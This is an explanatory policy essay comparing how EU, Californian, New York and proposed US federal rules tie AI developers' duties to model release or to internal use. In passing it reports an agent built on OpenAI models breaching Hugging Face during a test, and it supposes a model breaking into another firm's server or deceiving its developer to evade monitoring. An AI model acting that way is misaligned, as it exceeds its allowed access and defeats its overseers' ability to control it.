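# Arguments for Keeping AI Regulatory Duties Tied to Market Release

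## What does it mean to tie a developer's duties to release?

Laws and bills on advanced AI impose duties on the companies that build the most capable models, and each must specify when those duties begin. Many use a release trigger. Under such a rule, the developer has few or no duties under the AI law while it trains a model, tests it or uses it internally, and takes on duties when it makes the model available to people outside the company. The alternative is a development-stage rule, which binds the developer before any outsider has access. The choice matters because companies can use a new model internally for months before they sell it.

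### From training to release

A developer trains a general-purpose model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a body of text nearly as large as the public internet. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that pretraining once took about 99 percent of the computing budget, and cites industry estimates that post-training had risen to between 10 and 20 percent.

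Testing overlaps with the end of training. Staff and hired outsiders probe the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon, and look for ways to get around its refusals. They cannot test every task the model might be good at because there are too many.

The next stage is internal use, which many sources call "internal deployment". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defined it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The report noted that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. It also noted that outsiders know little about this stage, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that much of their own account is conjecture. It is more certain that companies experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including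 harmful ones, and are never released to the public. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that future in-house models would also have access to the company's computing clusters and code, and perhaps write access to the systems that train their successors.

After that, or alongside it, a developer may give limited access to a few outsiders, such as contract testers, pilot customers or a government laboratory. General release follows, through an app, through an interface that other firms' software can call, or through publication of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company can switch off an app, but it cannot recall weights. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites, so the model was generally released without Meta having decided to do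 so.

The stages have no clear boundaries, so a statute has to define them. If ten pilot customers get the model in June and everyone else gets it in August, the statute must already specify whether the June access counts as release.

### What a trigger is, and what it starts

A legal trigger is the fact that makes a rule apply. People use the term for both coverage, meaning which companies or models fall under the law, and timing, meaning when a covered company has to do something. The release trigger concerns timing. A law can combine any rule on coverage with any rule on timing. Ball and Ramakrishnan write mainly about coverage. They criticise laws that select models by the amount of computing used in training, and would instead select companies by their size or spending. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill among members of Congress. According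 to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly income from AI exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. These thresholds determine which developers have duties but leave open when the duties start.

What starts may be any of four kinds of duty, and they differ a good deal in how far they constrain the company.

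Disclosure is the lightest duty, since the developer may do as it likes as long as it makes the required disclosures. It may have to publish a safety plan, issue a report on each new model, or tell a government department about serious incidents. Anthropic's draft includes all three.

Risk assessment requires a developer to test its model for specified dangers and sometimes to let outsiders check the work. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have to report any imminent risk of the kinds the draft lists to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. A commentary in Fortune (2026) questioned the value of a single assessment before release, because no certifier can foresee every tool and setting that a system will meet, some of which do not exist on the day of the test. It called for continuous evaluation in real use. That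 objection is a reason to place the duty later in a model's life, not earlier.

A permission gate reverses the default, so that a developer may not proceed until a public body agrees. A gate placed before release is a pre-release approval. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a current example, the American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November 2026. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model, possibly extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 similarly provides for up to 30 days of government access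 before other trusted partners get the model, but participation is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed going much further than either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that her framework, which is not yet a bill, would make AI companies obtain a public charter and would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems.

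A developer exposed to a stop order may proceed by default, but an official can order it to halt if things look bad enough. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, includes such a clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. In recent US bills, a frontier model is roughly a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is roughly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's draft has a narrower version, in which the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge. The FRONTIER Act is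 not law and may change a good deal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill's co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it, possibly without Obernolte, to add disclosure and audit duties where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

### One model under two rules

To see what difference the timing makes, suppose a model finishes training on 15 January, starts writing code and running research experiments inside the company on 1 February, and reaches customers on 1 August. One country applies all four duties at release, while its neighbour applies the same four from the start of internal use. A permission review takes 30 days in both.

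| Duty | Release trigger | Rule that covers internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company publishes its report on 1 August | The company reports internal-use risks to the regulator from 1 February, and publishes a report on 1 August |
| Risk assessment | The company finishes it before 1 August | The company finishes it before 1 February and updates it before 1 August |
| Permission gate | The company submits the model by 2 July | The company submits the model by 2 January, before training has ended, or leaves it idle after 1 February |
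| Stop order | The government can act from 1 August | The government can act from 1 February |

For the six months between 1 February and 1 August, the two countries treat the same model differently. If the model breaks into another firm's server on 10 April while running an experiment, the company in the neighbouring country must report it, and the government may order a halt. In the country with the release trigger, the AI law neither requires a report nor lets the government stop the model. The general law still applies there, including the law on computer intrusion and negligence, so the company is not free of consequences.

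Some of the work under a release trigger comes before release. The company tests in spring and files its papers on 2 July only because it plans to release the model in August. If it decides in June to keep the model for its own research, it never has to file anything.

The permission row shows why rules on internal use usually don't require permission first. A 30-day review would delay the model until about two weeks after 1 February even if the company submitted it the day training ended, and a company that makes a new version every few weeks would be waiting much of the time. None of the four American proposals described above requires permission for internal use. Defenders of the release trigger most often have to argue against lighter measures, such as a reporting duty, an assessment, or a power to intervene in an emergency.

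A single law can also use both timings. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover development itself, so the company in the example could receive an order before 15 January, whatever date the bill set for its other duties. Whether a law is "tied to release" therefore depends on which duty is in question.

### Three positions that people confuse

There are at least three positions on what AI regulation should target. Tying duties to release belongs to the middle one, between regulating AI models and regulating what people do with them. Much of the public argument treats those two as the only choices.

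Use-only regulation would punish harmful conduct without regulating the AI model itself. Perault (2025) argued for it in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in the startups he wanted to protect. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, he argued, the law holds the attacker to account and does not dictate how hammers are made. Lawmakers likewise regulated websites and browsers but not the technical protocols beneath them. In his view, existing law on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade already covers most harms that people do with AI, and prosecutors need training and money to enforce it. The position still has supporters after the incidents of 2026. One is Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that was hit this year by a cyberattack involving OpenAI models. He said he was "not even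 sure that we need to reinvent the wheel", because the legal system for cyberattacks already works (Townhall, *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need*, 2026). His view deserves attention because his company was the victim, but his business also depends on people publishing models freely.

Release-tied duties fall on the developer, concern the model, and apply whether or not anyone has misused it. The closest familiar comparison is to medicines, which a company may sell only after proper testing.

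Development-stage rules apply before a model is released. They are compared to the rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them in the United States, and for dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register with the government and submit to inspection even if they sell nothing. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the policy organisation Centre for Future Generations (CFG), calls testing before deployment necessary but insufficient and asks states to decide in advance which systems are too risky to build. One of its reasons, that some dangerous abilities show up only after deployment, better supports watching released models than regulating training. Another is that someone may steal a dangerous model that the company had rightly decided never to release. This does support regulating the earlier stages, and duties triggered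 by release do not address it. Proposals for development-stage rules vary widely, from a periodic report on internal use to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

Defenders of the release trigger often borrow the language of use-only regulation, but it doesn't help their case. That position is the title of a 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. A duty that begins on 1 August is still a duty on a model, and Perault's complaints apply to it as much as to one that begins on 1 February. A startup needs lawyers and engineers to comply, the duty depends more on what the developer built than on what a criminal did, and hammer-makers have no such duty. Anyone persuaded by the hammer comparison should therefore oppose the duty at either date.

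Use-only regulation is not obviously lighter, either. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that it can be as onerous as regulating models, and often much more so, because the burden falls on everyone who adopts the technology, citing the EU AI Act and the state bills that followed it. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* endorses the same point, that rules based on use sound friendlier to the market but often end up far broader in scope.

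### Where the dispute came from

The argument took its present form in 2023, and parts of it are now dated. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed safety standards for both the development and the deployment of the most capable models. Its 24 listed authors, who did not necessarily endorse every claim, included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why such models were hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and the abilities spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. From these they concluded that regulation had to cover the whole life of the model. They wanted standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, which might include a licence to deploy a model widely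 and potentially another to develop it.

In arguing for the development licence, they anticipated most of the current arguments about internal use. Thieves can steal a model before release. Companies use models internally and test them on small groups first, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might also never release a model, but use it to produce inventions and sell those. Even so, they thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and feared that it could burden today's models out of proportion to their risks. They also worried that premature rules for a technology nobody yet understood would become hard to change, that regulation could strengthen incumbents, and that it might hamper the AI safety research it was meant to help.

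Critics answered that only applications should face regulation. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who had argued against such proposals in a 2023 essay, wrote that the maker of a model, like the maker of a web browser or a calculator, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it (quoted in Willison, 2024). He also wrote that if developers were liable for general-purpose tools, only big companies with large legal teams could build them. He would regulate high-risk uses in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Neither side set out to defend the release trigger, since Anderljung and colleagues wanted duties at both stages and Howard wanted them at neither. Its supporters therefore need a separate case, which rests on four arguments.

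Release is public, so a regulator can see and police it far more easily than work inside a company. Research needs room for trial and error, and duties that begin in the laboratory would slow it, including research on safety. Harm from a model that no outsider can use is still speculative, and the law should wait for firmer evidence. A government that controls development also controls research, code and computing, and it may not limit that power to the few models that were the reason for granting it.

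## Which laws start at release, and which already reach internal use?

The four arguments defend tying duties to release, but as of December 2026 few legislatures have such a rule, at least for the largest developers. California and New York have enacted laws that make those developers report to the state on risks from internal use. The European Union's AI Act probably covers some internal use, though lawyers dispute how much. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the bills before it differ sharply on whether to cover internal use.

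*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares four frameworks as they stood in January 2026: the AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It finds the same three weaknesses, to some degree, in every framework. The scope may be unclear, so a company can argue that its internal use falls outside the law. Assessment may happen at fixed points while the model changes from week to week. The regulator may have no way to learn which internal systems exist unless the company tells it.

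That finding is fair, but it groups very different laws together. A statute that requires quarterly reports but leaves a term undefined has a gap, and so does a bill whose ban never applies to internal use. A defender of the release trigger would object to the quarterly reports but could accept the ban, so the provisions need to be read one at a time.

### The European Union

The scope of the AI Act, set by Article 2(1), differs for systems and models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model together with the interface, tools and permissions that let it do something. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act covers a provider (roughly, the developer), wherever it is headquartered, when it places a system on the market, puts a system into service, or places a general-purpose model on the market. The list does not include putting a model into service.

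Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making a system or model available on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines "making available" as supplying a system or model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, either directly to the organisation that will use it or "for own use in the Union".

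The words "for own use" strongly suggest that the Act covers AI systems used only inside a company. A developer that gives a coding agent to its engineers in Paris has, on a natural reading, put a system into service, even if no outsider uses it. But the duties that matter most for advanced AI, to assess and mitigate systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), fall on providers of general-purpose models. So the developer will mainly want to know whether the model inside the agent is covered too.

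The argument that the EU AI Act does not cover a general-purpose model used only internally starts with the wording. Article 2(1)(a) uses "putting into service" for systems but omits it for models in the same sentence. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the obligations begin once the model is on the market. On this reading, a company could use its best model internally for a year and have no obligations as its provider.

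Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the Act usually covers a model used only inside the company that built it. Pistillo, who also co-wrote the Apollo Research report on internal use, accepts that the question is open. His main argument is that a model can do very little on its own, so a company that wants useful work from it connects it to tools, code and computing power, and the result is a system. Using that system in-house puts it into service under Article 3(11). Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The internal model then meets the requirement in Article 2(1), even if no customer has used it. On this reading, the Act excludes only a model that the company has not yet built into a working system.

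Pistillo's two further arguments are weaker. One relies on a broad reading of "commercial activity". The Commission's general guide to EU product rules explains the phrase as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation applies a similar phrase to goods that a trader uses in its own business. If the AI Act's phrase is read the same way, in-house use is a form of placing on the market. He concedes that this strains the ordinary meaning of the words and would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

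His other argument is that if internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them fell outside the Act, it would cover an in-house system built on a narrow, less capable model but miss one built on the most capable model. That result would be odd but perhaps intended. Pistillo notes a published commentary that describes the duties on general-purpose models as a "light" version of those on systems.

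The strongest text against Pistillo's position is a sentence in Recital 97, which he quotes in a footnote. Under that sentence, the obligations for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. The phrase "in any case" suggests that this exception prevails over the rule about models built into systems. However, EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, and a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo relies on that limit against another recital that would widen the Act's research exemption. A court that took "placing on the market" in its ordinary sense might well ask whether Recital 97 interprets the article or extends it.

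The European Commission leans towards covering internal use. Its guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The example also has to fit with the recital's exception, so it presumably means processes that a product depends on or that affect people's rights.

The Act probably covers an internal model that does work on which the company's products depend. Whether the Act covers a model used only for research on later models is less clear. The developer could argue that its experiments are not essential to any product it sells, and the regulator could reply that most research at a company that sells models is essential to its products. The research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) complicate the question further, and no court has yet ruled on any of this.

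Own use counts as putting a system into service only if it takes place "in the Union", so use by engineers who all work in San Francisco does not qualify. Article 2(1)(c) may still apply, because it covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs an AI research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff, who then use them. Neither provision would apply during the internal stage to a company that kept both the system and its results out of Europe until release.

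Companies that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, have made more specific promises. They have committed to assess and mitigate systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before market placement, and to go ahead with developing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The regulator sees most of the results only when the company places the model on the market, because the detailed Model Report, which includes evaluation results and a description of capabilities, is due then. The report must also describe how the company used the model before release, including any use in developing other models.

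Kwon and Casper found that when a model stays internal, the regulator mainly receives the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its procedures. Signatories must also report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life. Kwon and Casper's finding is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, citing an earlier version of Pistillo's paper, that Recital 97 brings most internal models within the Act. If building a model into an internal system places it on the market, the Model Report should be due at that point, which would close much of the gap they describe. If it does not, the gap is wider than they suggest, because the Code applies only to models already within the Act's scope, and its lifecycle commitments may not apply to a model that the company never releases.

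### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws are clearer. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Their provisions on internal use are nearly identical. Both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, and both require a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, so this duty, taken alone, is tied to release.

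Both statutes also give "large" frontier developers duties that apply before release. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight. It must review its risk assessments as part of any decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments. When it reports a critical safety incident, it must note whether the incident involved internal use.

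The model in the earlier example went into internal use on 1 February and was released to customers on 1 August. In California, the company would have to submit one confidential summary, and probably two, before publishing its report in August. If it decided in June to keep the model for its own research, it would no longer need to publish the August report but would still have to submit the summaries. If the break-in of 10 April met the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, the company would have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

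Neither statute defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper call this a critical ambiguity, since the word could refer to how long the company uses the model, how many staff use it, or how much the company relies on its output. A model can also drift from experiment into daily use without anyone making a decision that looks like deployment. The ambiguity weakens the review requirement, because a company can postpone the review by describing heavy use as testing. It matters less for the rest of the scheme, because in the provisions that Kwon and Casper quote, "extensively" qualifies only the review before a decision. The quarterly summary and the framework both cover catastrophic risk from "internal use" without that qualifier.

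Both laws are looser about changes made to a model after its assessment. The developer's framework must explain how the company decides that it has modified a model enough to require a new disclosure, so the company sets the threshold. Kwon and Casper describe a system that staff assess in January, then retrain daily and connect to new tools through February. By March its abilities may be quite different, even though no single change met the company's criteria. The next quarterly summary should reflect the difference, but it need not include the underlying test results.

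New York, unlike California, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. This rule applies from the development stage, but it is very light, because the statement identifies the company and doesn't describe its models. California protects employees who work on catastrophic safety risks when they report concerns, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for doing so. The New York act has no equivalent. New York's law is also limited to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

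Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had also passed a frontier safety bill before the main federal draft appeared in June 2026. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act lists the Illinois bill, SB 315, with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as "closely related" state statutes. The Illinois law therefore probably reaches internal use too, but this description doesn't prove it, since two statutes can share a reporting scheme and still differ on what triggers it.

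More states may follow. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in the year. The bill would require AI developers to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

### Bills in Congress

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would regulate both the development and the deployment of advanced AI. It would set up an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Anyone developing advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a system without complying, and it defines deployment as releasing the system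 or giving access to it outside the developer's custody.

A company that trained a very large model for its own research would therefore arguably have to cooperate with the department, but the ban would not apply to it. Kwon and Casper point out that the department can request material only from companies it knows about. A developer could run a powerful internal system for years without meeting its duty to take part, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released something. The senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. Congress has not enacted it, and like every other pending bill it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

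The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reaches further into the company. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan first published its ideas in June 2026 in a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and introduced the separate bill on 23 July. The bill as introduced defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. This definition determines the deployment date when the ten pilot customers get a model in June, two months before everyone else. If they are using it in their own businesses, the model is deployed in June and the transparency report is due by then. If they are mainly testing it for the developer, the deployment date is in August. A company that wanted the extra two months would have some incentive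 to call its pilot customers testers.

Several duties in the bill do not depend on deployment:

- A large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would cover the company's identity, offices, owners and contact persons. The penalty for going without one would be $10,000 a day.
- Its published framework would have to apply to every frontier model it has, and to explain how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally.
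- It would send the Department of Commerce a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use at least every three months, unless it agreed another reasonable schedule with the department.
- Every frontier developer, large or not, would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and specify whether it was associated with internal use.

Because the framework clause omits the word "extensively", a large developer would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally at all. This removes the ambiguity in the state laws but may catch some trivial uses. The definition of a critical safety incident also covers events inside the company, such as loss of control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts too, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially raises catastrophic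 risk.

The heaviest duty would apply to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. They would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess whether their safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months. Section 5(b) of the bill applies all of this to risks from internal use as well as from release.

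Even so, the U.S. House of Representatives bill specifically prohibits knowingly inaccurate statements in the transparency report published at deployment, but has no matching clause for the quarterly summaries of internal risk. The general federal offence of lying to a government agency would presumably cover those summaries.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach a floor vote in December. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the outline of Trahan's rewrite, released on 19 November, under which more protective state laws would survive. The rewrite would also expand incident reporting, according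 to Lau and colleagues. Trahan has not published the full text. The July wording is therefore the best guide to what the sponsors would require of internal use, but it does not reliably indicate what Congress will eventually vote on.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes much closer to a pure release trigger. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July in response to an incident OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, in which an agent built on its models breached Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The department would also receive incident reports within 15 days and could order a slowdown or shutdown.

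But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside a structured test with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would probably not have applied to it. The bill remains in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu has said he wants it passed before the new Congress sits.

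### How much of the release trigger is left

The table sets the provisions side by side as of December 2026.

| Law or bill | What counts as release | Duty that reaches internal use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Placing a model or system on the market; for systems, also putting into service, including own use | Disputed for models. If covered: risk assessment across the lifecycle, serious incident reports | Model duties in application since August 2025 |
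| California SB 53 | Giving a third party access | Framework, review before "extensive" use, quarterly confidential summaries, incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Giving a third party access | As in California, plus registration before development | Signed December 2025, effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably similar to California | Probably similar to California | Passed in 2026 |
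| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Access outside the developer's custody | Cooperation and material on request; the ban does not apply | In Senate committee since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Giving a third party access, except mainly for development or evaluation | Registration, framework, quarterly summaries, incident reports; outside assessment for the very large | In House committee, under revision |
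| AI Kill Switch Act | Offering the system to third parties | None in the terms Broadband Breakfast describes | In House committee |

Of the four kinds of duty, public disclosure about a particular model is still tied to release almost everywhere. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all tie the transparency report to third-party access, and the EU's Model Report is not due until market placement. Confidential reporting and risk assessment duties already reach internal use. Companies mostly design and run the risk assessments themselves, and the FRONTIER Act would require outside assessors only for the very largest firms.

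Requirements for government permission are still tied to release. The American AI Security Act would require a government examination before a model's first release, and the Hawley-Blumenthal ban also applies at release. Neither would require a company to get government permission before using its own model. Defenders of the release trigger have therefore kept the part they usually care about most, but keeping all duties at release would now require repealing part of the law in California and New York.

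A release trigger also remains for heavily funded developers with little revenue. The FRONTIER Act requires internal-use summaries, a framework and registration only from large developers, and California and New York likewise require internal-use summaries only from large ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer is large only if it has both spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months. A laboratory that spent several billion dollars of its investors' money, sold nothing and used its model only for its own research would fail the revenue test. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and could be subject to an emergency order, but it would not have to submit quarterly summaries of its internal use. Because it had released nothing, it would not have to produce a transparency report either.

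## Is release the only point at which a regulator can see and enforce?

California and New York already require companies to report on internal use, so regulators can do something before release. Defenders of release-based duties argue more specifically that release is the only point at which a regulator can check what a company reports or respond forcefully if the report reveals a problem.

A release happens on a specific date, which in the earlier example is 1 August, when customers get the model. From then on, people with no ties to the company use it, try to break it and publish what they find. Kwon and Casper list the signals that reach a regulator whether or not the company cooperates: the product's appearance on the market, complaints from users, analysis by researchers, press coverage and the attention of competitors. If a company calls its model harmless, a graduate student could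 show otherwise within a week. Customers also want a version that stays the same for a while, so the model staff assessed in July is roughly the one in use in September.

Internal use produces none of these signals, and it may have no clear starting date. Staff can adapt one assessed system into several variants for different jobs, and one AI system can call on others. Kwon and Casper point out that this makes it hard to specify where the "system" begins and ends, let alone assess it.

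A regulator can also withhold market access, which gives a company that expects revenue from a product a good reason to file its papers before release. Officials do not need inspectors to notice a product that went on sale without the required papers. This leverage applies wherever a company is based. A laboratory that moves its researchers from San Francisco to another country must still follow California's release rules if it wants Californian customers, but a rule on training may no longer bind it once the training moves.

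### Koonin's comparison with nuclear and biological weapons

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, makes the most detailed case that governments cannot verify what AI developers do. Koonin, a physicist and former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, wrote the paper for the Hoover Institution. He accepts that governments can regulate the use of AI within their borders, but argues that rules on developing more capable systems face three obstacles: nobody can verify compliance, countries have military and commercial reasons to cheat, and the benefits of AI in medicine, farming and education would make long restraint politically unsustainable.

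His argument about verification compares three technologies by how easily outsiders can detect their development. Nuclear weapons are the easiest to detect because satellites can photograph the enrichment plants and reactors, tests leave seismic and atmospheric traces, and inspectors can count the materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency works because it has facilities and materials to inspect, although Iraq, Libya and North Korea all evaded it for a time.

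A good laboratory and the right expertise may be enough to make a biological weapon, but companies that synthesise DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and large trials need human or animal subjects. A government that vaccinated its own population before an attack would also leave traces.

Koonin puts AI at the far end, with nothing equivalent to detect. He argues that a data centre training a language model differs only in degree from one handling advertising or financial analysis, that anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, and that the methods are already published. For example, he says that training a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on a rented cloud cluster is indistinguishable from weather forecasting, and that a determined person needs only a credit card and a cloud account.

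This is a strong argument against a treaty that would require every country to limit AI development. It applies much less to SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act, whose heavier duties fall on a few large companies that regulators can already name. Koonin draws the same distinction, writing that the verification problem "does not make domestic oversight pointless", because a government can still create transparency and accountability within its own jurisdiction. He also complains that a treaty would bind democracies more tightly than their rivals, because compliance in democracies would be "genuine and observable". If officials can observe whether American companies comply, the difficulty of observing foreign ones is no reason to ignore internal use at home.

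A foreign laboratory that never offers its model in the United States escapes American rules on release as well as those on training.

Koonin doesn't endorse release as the right moment for regulation, either. He expects that safety tests as a condition of release would be ineffective, given the breadth of the risks, the many ways people can use a model and the speed of technical change. Instead of pre-release approval, he favors measures that don't depend on a release. He recommends that frontier developers operating in the United States keep detailed internal records of their models' capabilities, safety evaluations, adversarial tests and incidents, and that a designated government body have confidential access to them. He also sees merit in letting supervisors require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis.

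He cautions that documentation rules can decay into "compliance theater" and that supervisors would lack the leverage over AI companies that they have over banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread out its work or publish its models.

The rest of his programme is for a world in which other countries keep developing AI whatever the United States does. He would protect critical infrastructure and model weights, keep American companies in the lead, and seek narrow international agreements on uses such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons, with DNA screening as the template. He would also publicly fund interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network has learned. If that research succeeded, it would make later oversight easier, including oversight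 of unreleased models.

### How visible is a large training run?

Koonin's rented-cloud example is much smaller than the training runs that the American laws cover, and a little arithmetic shows by how much.

The laws generally start at 10^26 computing operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that peak, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so reaching 10^26 in that time requires about 32,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the cluster draws roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 average American homes.

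By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. Koonin's model has 70 billion parameters, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, put the training text of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about one-sixteenth of the legal threshold. The table also shows a 10^26-operation run that a company stretches over a year to make it less conspicuous. The table assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

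| | 10^26 operations in 90 days | 10^26 operations in a year | Koonin's 70-billion-parameter model in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-class chips | About 32,000 | About 8,000 | About 2,000 |
| Power | About 45 MW | About 11 MW | About 3 MW |
| Rental cost | About $140 million | About $140 million | About $9 million |

These are rough figures. Newer chips do more work with less power, and a different assumption about efficiency would move all three columns together.

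Koonin is right about the smallest job. Two thousand chips could go unnoticed in a large commercial cloud, and many organisations could pay the $9 million. A regulator would struggle to find every such project, and some of them might matter. But a 10^26-operation run involves a chip supplier or cloud company, an electricity utility and probably a lender, all of whom know who the customer is. Stretching the run over a year makes it less visible but delays the model by nine months.

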